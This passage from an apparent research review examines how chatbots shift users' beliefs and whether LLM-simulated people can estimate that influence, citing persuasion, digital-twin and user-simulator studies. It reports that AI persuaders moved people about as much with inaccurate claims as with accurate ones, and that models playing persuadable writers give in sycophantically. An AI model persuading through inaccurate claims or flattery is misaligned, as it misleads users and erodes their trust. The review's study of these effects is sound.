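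That range exaggerates how much people differ. If all of the roughly 350 people had the same 67.5% chance of going along with the AI on each question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and about seven people would go along with it on all ten questions. The actual standard deviation was 20 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is still considerable. The person at 10% is also hard to explain by luck. But the rates include questions where people knew the answer and needed no persuading, so part of the remaining variation comes from differences in knowledge rather than susceptibility.

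Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, likewise conclude that whether persuasion succeeds depends partly on the listener's traits, such as cooperativeness and susceptibility to rhetoric. We can't tell how common highly susceptible people are from the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, because the logs all came from people who had already experienced delusions.

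Counting converts doesn't settle the question either, because someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a convert while someone who moves from 5 to 45 does not. In the 2026 study, 48% of the people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

The evidence against large differences between groups is therefore much stronger than the evidence against large differences between individuals. A model fitted to group averages could be accurate for every group it was tested on and still be badly wrong about the people a system affects most.

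### Equal averages and unequal penalties

Suppose a chatbot shifts ten people by 5 points each, and another shifts one person in ten by 50 points and leaves the other nine alone. Three reasonable ways of measuring the shift rank them differently:

| Measure | Ten people shift by 5 | One of ten shifts by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 5 | 5 |
| Average squared shift | 25 | 250 |
| Share of people who shift by more than 20 | 0% | 10% |

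A penalty on the average shift is the same for both chatbots. A designer who thinks that transforming one person is worse than slightly influencing ten could penalise the average squared shift instead, which makes the second chatbot's penalty ten times as large. The average squared shift equals the square of the average shift plus the variance between people. The squared average is 25 for both chatbots, but the variance is 0 for the first and 225 for the second. Randomised experiments estimate the average well but the variance poorly, so the squared penalty, which would protect the minority who change a lot, is hard to estimate.

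Measurement error makes this worse. If each rating has an error of 7 points and the designer squares people's raw changes, the errors add about 98 to both penalties, raising them to 123 and 348. What should be a tenfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. A model that predicts the average response for everyone makes the opposite mistake and would give both chatbots a penalty of 25.

Long-term effects have the same ambiguity. In the 2026 study, the average shift fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after ten months. This could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their original shift, or that about one person in seven kept all of it and everyone else returned to their old view. If everyone had started with the same 12.9-point shift, the average squared shift after ten months would be about 3.6 in the first case and 25 in the second.

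### Using a chatbot again and again

People who talk to a chatbot every day may discuss the same question many times, and the effect of a single conversation tells us little about the effect of repeated ones. Suppose the 10-point effect from earlier fades by about 11% a week, which leaves 60% after a month. The person starts at 50 and has the same kind of conversation every week for six months.

| What each new conversation does | Shift right after the last conversation |
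|---|---|
| Adds another 10 points | 86 points |
| Closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 100 | 35 points |
| Has half the effect of the one before | 1 point |

The first assumption would put the person at 136 on a scale that ends at 100, so it must fail at some point. The other two are possible. Both start with the same 10-point effect, but one predicts a large lasting shift and the other predicts almost none.

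Some evidence suggests that people become harder to persuade over time. In the quiz study by Liu and colleagues, people followed the AI less as the questions went on, whereas human persuaders did not lose influence. The researchers attributed this to quiz takers discovering that the AI was unreliable. But the quiz took place within one session, and the AI argued for wrong answers about half the time. An assistant that is nearly always right about recipes and train times may gain trust with use, and that trust could make it more persuasive on politics. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Their participants could return for further sessions, but within a study each session covered a different issue.

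Studies of companionship follow people for longer, though they measure feelings and habits more than beliefs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less time with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. Interaction logs have the same selection problem. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results can be used to compare types of chatbot but not to tell how the same people would have felt without one.

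The habit models predict that a stock of past use can keep growing after each conversation's effect on beliefs has faded. A designer who bases a penalty only on measured opinions could therefore miss a user's growing attachment. If the designer measures only time spent with a chatbot, they could mistake a useful tool for a harmful one.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

Single-conversation experiments show fairly reliably that an AI told to argue for a position can move people towards it, and that most of a shift in political views fades within months. The size of the effect in one setting is a much less reliable guide to its size in another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness. About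 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The choice of model, the subject and the form of the conversation together seemed to account for most of those differences, although seven studies are too few to be sure. The later finding that AI is more persuasive than expert humans involved newer models and a particular set-up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the message length and writing speed of the coached debaters, its effect dropped by 4.2 points and its lead over them disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. A user dynamics model might therefore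 use the number of claims to predict a chatbot's average effect. But 13 group averages can't show how an individual responds to one more claim, and persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways.

Other chatbots may have hardly any effect. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, opinions barely moved, though they moved somewhat more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Views on either side were most likely to change in turns where participants told stories from their own lives. A designer who assumed that any political conversation would have the 13-point effect from the 2026 study would greatly overestimate the influence of a chatbot like this one.

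The participants were unusual too. They were paid, had agreed to take part and often kept talking for 15 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues say is hard to reproduce outside a survey. In the election study, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone who asks an assistant for help with a tax form doesn't expect a political argument and may not notice one. They could be easier to persuade because they are not on their guard, or harder because they are thinking about the form.

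Ordinary use also spreads influence over many subjects. Costello and colleagues found that a conversation about one conspiracy theory can change beliefs about others. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two further experiments, with 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump or the killing of Charlie Kirk. The results suggest that a single conversation might make people less receptive to conspiracy theories about later events. If so, a questionnaire given at the time could not measure the whole shift, because some of the affected beliefs are about events that had not yet happened.

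## Whether LLM-simulated people change their minds as real people do

Experiments that follow people for months are too slow and expensive to repeat for every policy considered during training, and it would be unethical to expose real users to a manipulative policy just to measure its effect. Some researchers therefore use simulated people, which are large language models prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or type of person would. A designer could have a simulated person talk to every candidate assistant and measure how its answers change within minutes.

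### How to build a simulated person

The simplest method is to describe the person in the prompt. In one example from *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the model plays a 41-year-old woman who has a master's degree, works in finance, lives in a rural area and identifies as a Republican. The prompt also contains her opinion on the topic and her reasons for it, and the researchers add her conversations with other people as they happen.

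Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, studied simulations of specific real people, known as digital twins. Each prompt contained one person's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences, roughly 128,000 characters in all. An earlier study they describe used transcripts of two-hour interviews instead.

Fine-tuning changes the model as well as the prompt. Chuang and colleagues collected thousands of examples, each pairing everything a participant had seen up to some point with what that participant wrote next. Training on these examples adjusts the model to make the participant's real reply more probable.

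A simulated person has all three parts of a user dynamics model. The hidden state is the text in the prompt, including the record of past conversations. The rule of change is how the language model processes new text, and the choice model is how it picks an answer when asked for its opinion. To estimate an induced shift, a designer would run the simulated person through a month of conversations with the assistant, run it again through the baseline, ask the same question at the end of both runs, and subtract the baseline answer from the other.

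The main advantage of a language model over the hand-built models is that it takes the message itself as input. Weighted averaging needs someone to decide what position a message supports and how much weight it carries, whereas a language model can respond to any message, including one that isn't in any log. But nobody can inspect the assumptions about people built into a language model as they can with a formula, so the only way to find out whether its responses are right is to compare them with those of real people.

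### How well digital twins tell people apart

The best evidence for simulation comes from two earlier studies that Peng and colleagues describe. Both divided the share of a person's answers that their LLM twin matched by the share that the person repeated when asked again. For example, a twin that matches 68% of the answers of someone who repeats 80% of them scores 85%. Twins built from interviews with over 1,000 people scored 85% on a large American social survey. Twins built from the survey answers of over 2,000 people scored 88%.

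Peng and colleagues doubt that these scores show much individual insight. The second study did not check whether a short demographic description would have done as well, and the language models may have met some of the well-known test questions in training. They therefore invited the people from the second study back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from privacy preferences to willingness to share a news article. They compared each person's answers with those of the twin:

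| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's length, so a model can easily score well without knowing anything about individuals. If half of a group answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 5, a model that answers 4 for everybody has an accuracy of 0.92. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. At a correlation of about 0.2, the twins' answers account for only 4% of the variation between people. The 500 answers raised the correlation but did not make the twins significantly more accurate than the demographic facts alone did.

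Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern. On most questions in a set of reasoning tasks, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real answers was below 0.30. When they compared all of one person's answers with those of the twin, the correlations were medium to large. A twin can do well on this second comparison just by reproducing which questions most people answer with a high number. The twins' predictions improved when the prompt included information relevant to the trait being predicted. For personality, a relevant selection of past answers worked nearly as well as all of them.

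Zhang and Ma also used survey data from successive stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date or what was happening at the time made little difference to their accuracy, which for one model stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. Twins that respond so little to events are poorly suited to predicting a baseline.

The other result concerns anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Asked how many countries are in Africa, three of the models correctly answered 54 at least 93% of the time, whatever number they were shown first. Such a twin has too much factual knowledge to be misled as a person would be, so its answers would understate the influence of a misleading number.

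Twins are more useful for estimating averages. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the real people's by 0.35 standard deviations, making it about as accurate as the average from a survey of eight to ten real people. That could be useful for a first look at a question. But many penalty designs depend on knowing which individuals change a lot, and twins that barely distinguish one person from another can't provide that information.

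### After reading a few comments

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether language models can predict how a person's opinion will change, which is a different task from giving that person's opinion. They asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from the Reddit forum r/changemyview and rated the statement again. Six language models then simulated every participant. The prompt gave the participant's real first rating, demographic details, personality scores and familiarity with the topic, along with the same three comments.

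| Model | People's average final rating minus the model's | Average size of the error | Agreement on which comments were most convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

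The first column of numbers is encouraging, since only Llama had a statistically significant tendency to err in one direction. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5-Mini was almost exactly right on average, yet it missed the typical participant's final rating by 0.82 points on a scale four points long. The last column shows how closely the models' rankings of the comments matched people's, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The rankings were essentially unrelated, so even when a model got the final rating right, it may have done so for the wrong reason.

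Predicting that nobody changes their mind would give an average error equal to the average size of people's real changes. Without a comparison to this baseline, an error of 0.64 is not evidence that a model predicts change. Pohl and colleagues did not make the comparison, and the standard deviation they report for the size of people's changes, 0.87 points, is too little to tell whether the models would do better. If 61% of ratings stayed the same, while 23% moved by one point, 11% by two and 5% by three, the standard deviation would be 0.87 and the average change 0.60, so the baseline would beat all six models. If instead 45% stayed the same and 35%, 15% and 5% moved by one, two and three points, the standard deviation would again be 0.87, but the average change would be 0.80 and four of the models would beat the baseline. The researchers have released their data, so anyone thinking of using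 these models can run the comparison.

Simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people but usually by less, and in most models they gave too few extreme answers. If two in ten real people shift by 2 points and four in ten simulated people shift by 1, the average shift is 0.4 in both groups, but the average squared shift is 0.8 for the real people and 0.4 for the simulated ones. A penalty on the squared shift, meant to protect the few who change a lot, would then be half as large as it should be.

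The simulated shift also depended on how the question was worded. When people simulated by Gemini rated the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, their support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points after the comments. When they rated the opposite statement, it fell by only 0.05. Real people's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively, and the difference between the two wordings was not significant. A designer using the simulation could therefore get estimates that differ tenfold depending on the wording.

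The results were much worse when Pohl and colleagues withheld the real first ratings and had the models guess them from the rest of the description. All six models guessed too few strong opinions, and the final ratings based on those guesses were systematically wrong. Removing the demographic and personality details but keeping the first rating made no consistent difference in the three models they tested this way. Those details also hardly predicted how real participants changed, which fits the evidence that demographic groups respond similarly to persuasion. A designer would therefore gain more from asking users what they think about a topic than from collecting their demographic and personality details.

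The simulations may even be less human than they look, because the comments are public and the models could have been trained on them, together with other people's reactions.

### Which arguments persuade

Readers on r/changemyview mark a reply with a delta when it has changed their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used these marks to build 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the post writer's mind. Eight language models played the writer and judged each reply separately.

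The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for answering "yes" to everything. Chen and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, kappa is 1 minus twice the error rate. It ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so averaging several models would not remove their shared errors.

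Models with similar error rates could give very different estimates of influence. Half of the replies had changed the writer's mind. Judging from the errors that Chen and colleagues report, GLM-4.7 predicted a change for about 33% of replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for about 80%. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the writer's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the writer, it predicted a change for only about 20%, and its error rate hardly changed. All eight models predicted fewer changes of mind as observers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the writer tends to give in to whoever is arguing with it, as sycophantic chatbots do.

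People and models did respond to some of the same things. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both, and both found long or firmly worded posts harder to overturn. They differed on other cues:

| Feature | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Reply shares few words with the post | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Reply uses words of certainty, such as "certainly" | More persuasive | No clear effect |
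| Reply uses "we" and "our" | No clear effect | Less persuasive |
| Post uses "I" and "my" often | No clear effect | Easier to persuade |
| Reply appeals only to emotion | Persuades 42% of the time | Persuades 24% of the time |
| Reply combines reasoning, emotion and credibility | Persuades 57% of the time | Persuades 66% of the time |

Only about 1% of replies were purely emotional, so the figures for them are uncertain. If the pattern holds, simulations would underestimate the influence of a chatbot that persuades people through emotion.

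The test was hard because the models had no information about the writer beyond the post, and a human reader with so little information might also do badly. Some writers may also have changed their minds without awarding a delta, or only after further discussion. But Pohl and colleagues gave their models a detailed description of each person and still found that the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing, so missing information about the person is probably not the whole explanation.

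### When a simulation feeds on its own output

In both studies, the models started from what a real person had written or reported. In a simulated month of chatbot use, only the first day would start that way. Each later conversation would start from an opinion the model had produced. Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up as a result, and call this buildup simulation drift.

Suppose each exchange moves a simulated person 5% of the way towards neutral. On a scale from −2 to 2, someone who strongly agrees drops from 2 to 1.9 after one exchange, an error that might easily go unnoticed in a test of that length. After 20 exchanges, they are at 0.72. If the baseline run has the same flaw, subtracting it doesn't solve the problem, because a 1-point difference that the assistant caused at the start would also have shrunk to 0.36 by the end. The designer would conclude that the assistant's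 influence fades.

Chuang and colleagues compared simulated discussions with real ones. Their dataset covers 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, each group discussing one of 107 controversial topics. Participants privately rated their opinion from 1 to 6 before and after the discussion. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted with a different member of their group. The researchers simulated all four members of each group, starting from their real descriptions, first opinions and first posts. In one version, the models always saw what the real participants had written so far. In the other, everything they saw after the first posts came from the simulated participants.

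The simulated groups agreed too fast. The next table shows how much the standard deviation of private opinions within a group changed during the discussion, when the models worked from their own output. A more negative number means opinions moved closer together.

| | New groups, before fine-tuning | New groups, after fine-tuning | New topics, before fine-tuning | New topics, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
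| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.58 | −0.08 | −0.67 | −0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.48 | −0.22 | −0.62 | −0.20 |
| Real people | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

One participant in the study said in all three rounds that they strongly distrusted the mainstream news. When Llama simulated this person without fine-tuning, the simulated participant said they had changed their mind, and went from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing that news organisations report well on the government. With fine-tuning, the simulated participant still strongly disagreed. In general, real participants tended to move towards the views of the person they had talked to, and participants simulated without fine-tuning did so too strongly.

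Fine-tuning corrected much of this, even for topics outside the training data. It did less to improve predictions of how each person would change. On new groups, the average error in the predicted change of private opinion fell from 1.73 to 0.90 points for Llama, but only from 1.26 to 1.18 for Mistral. A simulated group can converge by the right amount even if the wrong members change their opinions. The researchers used examples from the test set to choose which version of each trained model to keep, which may slightly overstate the gains.

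The Llama model made larger errors when it worked from its own output than when it saw what people had really written, even after fine-tuning. A test with another model, GPT-4o-mini, suggests one reason. When Chuang and colleagues removed the first opinion and first post from its prompts, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. The reminder of what a person first thought seems to work like the permanent pull toward initial opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and without it the simulated participants moved closer to agreement. The designer of a simulation covering several months would have to decide how long to keep that reminder, because keeping it throughout may make the simulated people too stubborn.

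Chuang and colleagues also fitted the much simpler DeGroot model to the real participants. In their version, a person's private opinion moves about 8% of the way towards a partner's public position in each round. This estimate is rough because the formula uses each person's first partner in every round, but it is one of the few such rates to come from real people. The fitted formula was good at predicting how much each group would converge, although on average it predicted too much convergence in public opinions. A designer should therefore check that a language model predicts change better than a formula with one or two fitted numbers. The discussions lasted less than half an hour, so they can't show how well either method would predict change over months.

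### Changes of mind that never happened

A simulated person's answers to two surveys may differ even if nothing happens to them in between, because a language model usually gives each possible answer some probability and then draws one at random. Suppose a simulated person has a 90% chance of supporting a policy each time they are asked. Two independent answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that 18% of such people had changed their minds.

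*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared this false change with how much Americans' answers changed when they took a survey twice, ten days apart. Real people moved from one side of the scale to the other in 8.1% of cases. The standard simulations, run on Qwen3.8-27B, did so in 14.9–18.1%.

Researchers had partly brought this on themselves while trying to solve another problem. A simulated person who has only a demographic description tends to follow the party line on everything. In the simulations that Bang and colleagues tested, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in real people. Common remedies are to make the model choose its answers more randomly, to tell it that people hold mixed views, or to give each person a life story. These weaken the correlations, but mostly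 by making everyone less consistent. Bang and colleagues instead give simulated people differences that last:

1. Draw a level of political engagement for each person, a set of priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and some issues on which the person is more liberal or conservative than others in their party. People with low engagement depart from their party more often. All of this goes into the prompt and stays the same whenever the person answers.
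2. Read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer.
3. Sharpen these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and rescaling them to add up to 1. With two possible answers, a split of 60% to 40% becomes about 94% to 6%, and the chance of two conflicting answers falls from 48% to 12%.
4. Adjust the results so that the totals for the whole population and for each party match published survey figures.

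Simulated people built this way switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the rate among real people. The method needs both the lasting differences and the sharpening. Sharpening the answers of simulated people who had only a demographic description made members of the same party nearly identical. Without sharpening, simulated people with the lasting differences were only about half as consistent as real people.

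The 7.4% switching rate does not carry over to other models. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the same settings produced a rate of 0.4%, far below that of real people. The method also draws each simulated person's lasting differences at random instead of learning them from a real person, so it can reproduce a population's answers but not a particular user's. Simulated people with stable answers also do not necessarily react to messages as real people do, and those in this study still overreacted to news stories.

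Random switches, like errors in survey ratings, largely cancel out when a designer averages over many simulated people. But if the penalty adds up the size of each person's shift, they make an assistant with no effect look harmful. If the model's answer probabilities are available, the designer can avoid this by comparing those instead of single sampled answers. Otherwise, the designer can run each simulated person through the baseline twice to measure how much they appear to change without the assistant. The right amount is above zero, because some of the 8.1% of real people's answers that switched sides probably reflect real changes of mind.

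## Why realistic simulated answers can give wrong estimates of influence

Researchers call a simulation realistic if its answers resemble real people's answers on average, in their spread or person by person. A simulation can come close to the real answers both with and without an assistant and still be wrong about how much the assistant changes them, and the penalty depends on that change.

Suppose that support for a policy averages 50 out of 100 among people without an assistant and 55 among people who use one for a month:

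| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Simulation A | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 40 | 45 | 5 |

Simulation A is never more than 3 points off, but it predicts no influence. Simulation B is 10 points too low in both conditions, yet it gets the effect exactly right because the shared error cancels when we subtract one condition from the other.

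A simulation can predict most individuals' answers correctly and still give a wrong estimate of influence. Suppose 50% of people without the assistant support the policy and 60% of those with it do, and a simulation gets 90% of people right in each group. If all its mistakes in the first group count opponents as supporters, and all its mistakes in the second count supporters as opponents, it will show 60% support without the assistant and 50% with it, reversing the true difference. This is the worst case, but less one-sided errors can also bias the estimate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

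### A test on 59,508 people

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulations. The data came from a project that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of eleven climate interventions or to a control group. Participants in one intervention learned how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and those in another wrote a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, people would work to have planted. Li and Ji rescaled all three to run from 0 to 100.

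Three language models then simulated every participant from a profile that included age, education, possessions and political views. For people who had received an intervention, the prompt also contained its text. Li and Ji compared the results with two simple regressions that used the same background information:

| | Average error per person | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
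| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The language models' errors about individuals were only 1.07 times as large as the regressions' errors, but their errors about effects were 2.1 times as large. An error of 9 points would be much larger than many real effects, such as the 1.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found ten months after a political conversation.

The regressions had an advantage, because Li and Ji fitted them to the responses of 80% of the real participants in each condition but gave the language models only the text of each intervention. So the result doesn't mean that a regression could predict the effect of an untried message. Some of the error in both methods is also probably due to chance, because Li and Ji compared effects country by country, with an average of only 80 people per condition in each country. If answers have a standard deviation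 of 25 points, an effect measured from two groups of 80 will typically be about 3 points off.

A simulator designer who has no experimental results to check against will usually choose the prompt that gives the most realistic answers. Li and Ji chose a prompt this way, using 5,093 people from the control group. That prompt, which included the real answers of six similar participants, reduced the error per person in all three models but increased the error in the estimated effect in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

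Another prompt had the model work out a person's values and beliefs before predicting their answers. This reduced the error in the estimated effect in 8 of the 9 combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Its results for realism were mixed, so a designer choosing prompts for realism would probably have rejected it.

Li and Ji suggest that the models infer what people do from what they believe. The correlation between climate belief and tree planting was only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. When Li and Ji rewrote interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but those on tree planting followed no clear pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the prompt about values gave the best estimates of effects even though it raised the correlation to 0.75, further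 still from the human figure.

Li and Ji also found no consistent link between realism and accurate estimates of effects in two further climate experiments, which had 20,785 participants in total. All this evidence comes from one topic and from three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) that were far behind the best available by late 2026. Li and Ji acknowledge that larger, newer or fine-tuned models might do better.

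### Why other studies report good predictions

Earlier research had seemed much more encouraging. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and used GPT-4 to simulate the participants. Across 476 effects, the simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised their published results.

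Hullman and colleagues describe a replication by Cui and colleagues of 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but the correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was only about 0.5. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation. A penalty based on such a simulator would often apply to an assistant that had no detectable influence. Both teams found that the simulated effects were too large on average.

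These findings are compatible with those of Li and Ji, partly because a correlation doesn't measure the size of effects. If three messages actually shift people by 1, 2 and 3 points and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. A designer could correct for this by dividing the penalty's weight, λ, by three. But if the simulation predicts three times the real effect of one assistant and half that of another, no single weight will correct both.

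A correlation also depends on how much the true effects vary. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to the true effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 8 points across experiments, the correlation is about 0.85. If their standard deviation is only 2 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.37. An archive of 70 experiments mixes very different treatments, whereas a designer choosing between versions of one assistant may be comparing nearly equal effects.

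The studies also used different models and tasks. Hewitt and colleagues used a larger model to predict survey results in one well-documented country, while Li and Ji used smaller models in 62 countries and included an outcome that required people to do some work. But a newer model can still get effect sizes wrong. GPT-6-Sol overestimated the effect in the shopping trial that Zhao and colleagues simulated. Simulations therefore look useful for deciding which messages or assistants to test on people first, but much less reliable for setting the size of a penalty.

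### What more computing power would improve

If larger models were both more realistic and more accurate about effects, a designer could wait for better simulators. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these, whether realism improves as models grow. They evaluated 85 models that shared a design and training data but differed in size and in the computing power used to train them. The models had to predict survey opinions in different countries, choices in psychology experiments, and Americans' 2019 answers to a long-running survey, based on the same people's answers in earlier rounds going back to 1986.

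Predictions improved steadily with computing power in all three areas. Ziems and colleagues then used 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how much these improvements would raise accuracy. In one experiment where people learn by trial and error which options pay best, they estimate that about 40 times as much computing power would raise accuracy from 72% to 90%. But for at least a third of the experimental tasks, they don't expect greater scale alone to improve predictions. These include tasks that measure people's attitudes to risk and how people apply what they learned in one task to a related one. A model's general ability was also only weakly related to how well it predicted opinions in countries that English-language web pages cover poorly, such as Pakistan and Myanmar.

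Forecasts over years improved most slowly. The best model predicted 65% of the 2019 answers, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power. In their fits, extra computing power reduces the model's error slowly, and each reduction in error adds little accuracy. They note that language models are weak at handling sequences of events. Some of the difficulty probably lies in the task itself, because someone's answers can change after a divorce or an illness that their earlier answers didn't predict.

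If the trend continued, accuracy would level off at about 77%, but this is only a rough estimate because it extends a straight line well beyond the data.

The slow progress matters because a baseline requires a long-term forecast of someone's answers. The faster progress on opinions and choices doesn't show that estimates of influence will improve, because Ziems and colleagues scored how well models predict answers, not how well they predict differences between conditions. They also tested only language models that had not yet been trained further to be helpful assistants.

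### Simulated users who are too cooperative

Companies already use simulated users to test assistants in live conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI agent.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to supply all the details at once, and when the agent made mistakes they usually tried another approach, whereas people might complain. GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations more favourably than people did. A designer who relied on simulated users could overestimate how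 useful an assistant is for tasks, as well as misjudge its influence.

Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct these faults. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They tried this on only 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

Simulated users' excess cooperation can distort an estimate of influence if it varies with what the assistant does. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence that it does. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues were acting out goals they had been given, so they had no real decision to make. Chen instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator received the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's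 next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

| What the agent had just done | Real customers considering a purchase | Simulated customers considering a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Made a sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Pressed for a decision | 41.4% | 52.1% |

The simulation was nearly right after a neutral question but 30 points too high after a pitch. The difference between the two cases is about 42 points for real customers and 71 for simulated ones, so the simulation makes pitching look far more influential than it was. Neither figure is a true treatment effect, because the agent chose when to pitch. An error like this does not cancel when a designer compares a pushy assistant with a restrained one.

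Chen's main result is harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), simulated messages scored 0.09 too high for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the errors became −0.19 for buyers and 0.10 for non-buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, because the gap between the two groups' errors barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.29.

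But even a perfect forecaster would show such a gap. Imagine two customers whose conversations have been identical so far. One is about to ask the price and later buys, while the other is about to write "busy" and stop replying. The best possible forecast is the same for both, so it is too low for the buyer and too high for the non-buyer. The instruction may therefore have worked better than Chen thinks, since it brought the average error close to zero. The comparison by sales tactic is stronger evidence of a fault because it doesn't depend on what customers did later, although Chen reports it only for the original prompt. The study also covers only one service, and no human checked the language model's classifications.

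### Training simulators on human data

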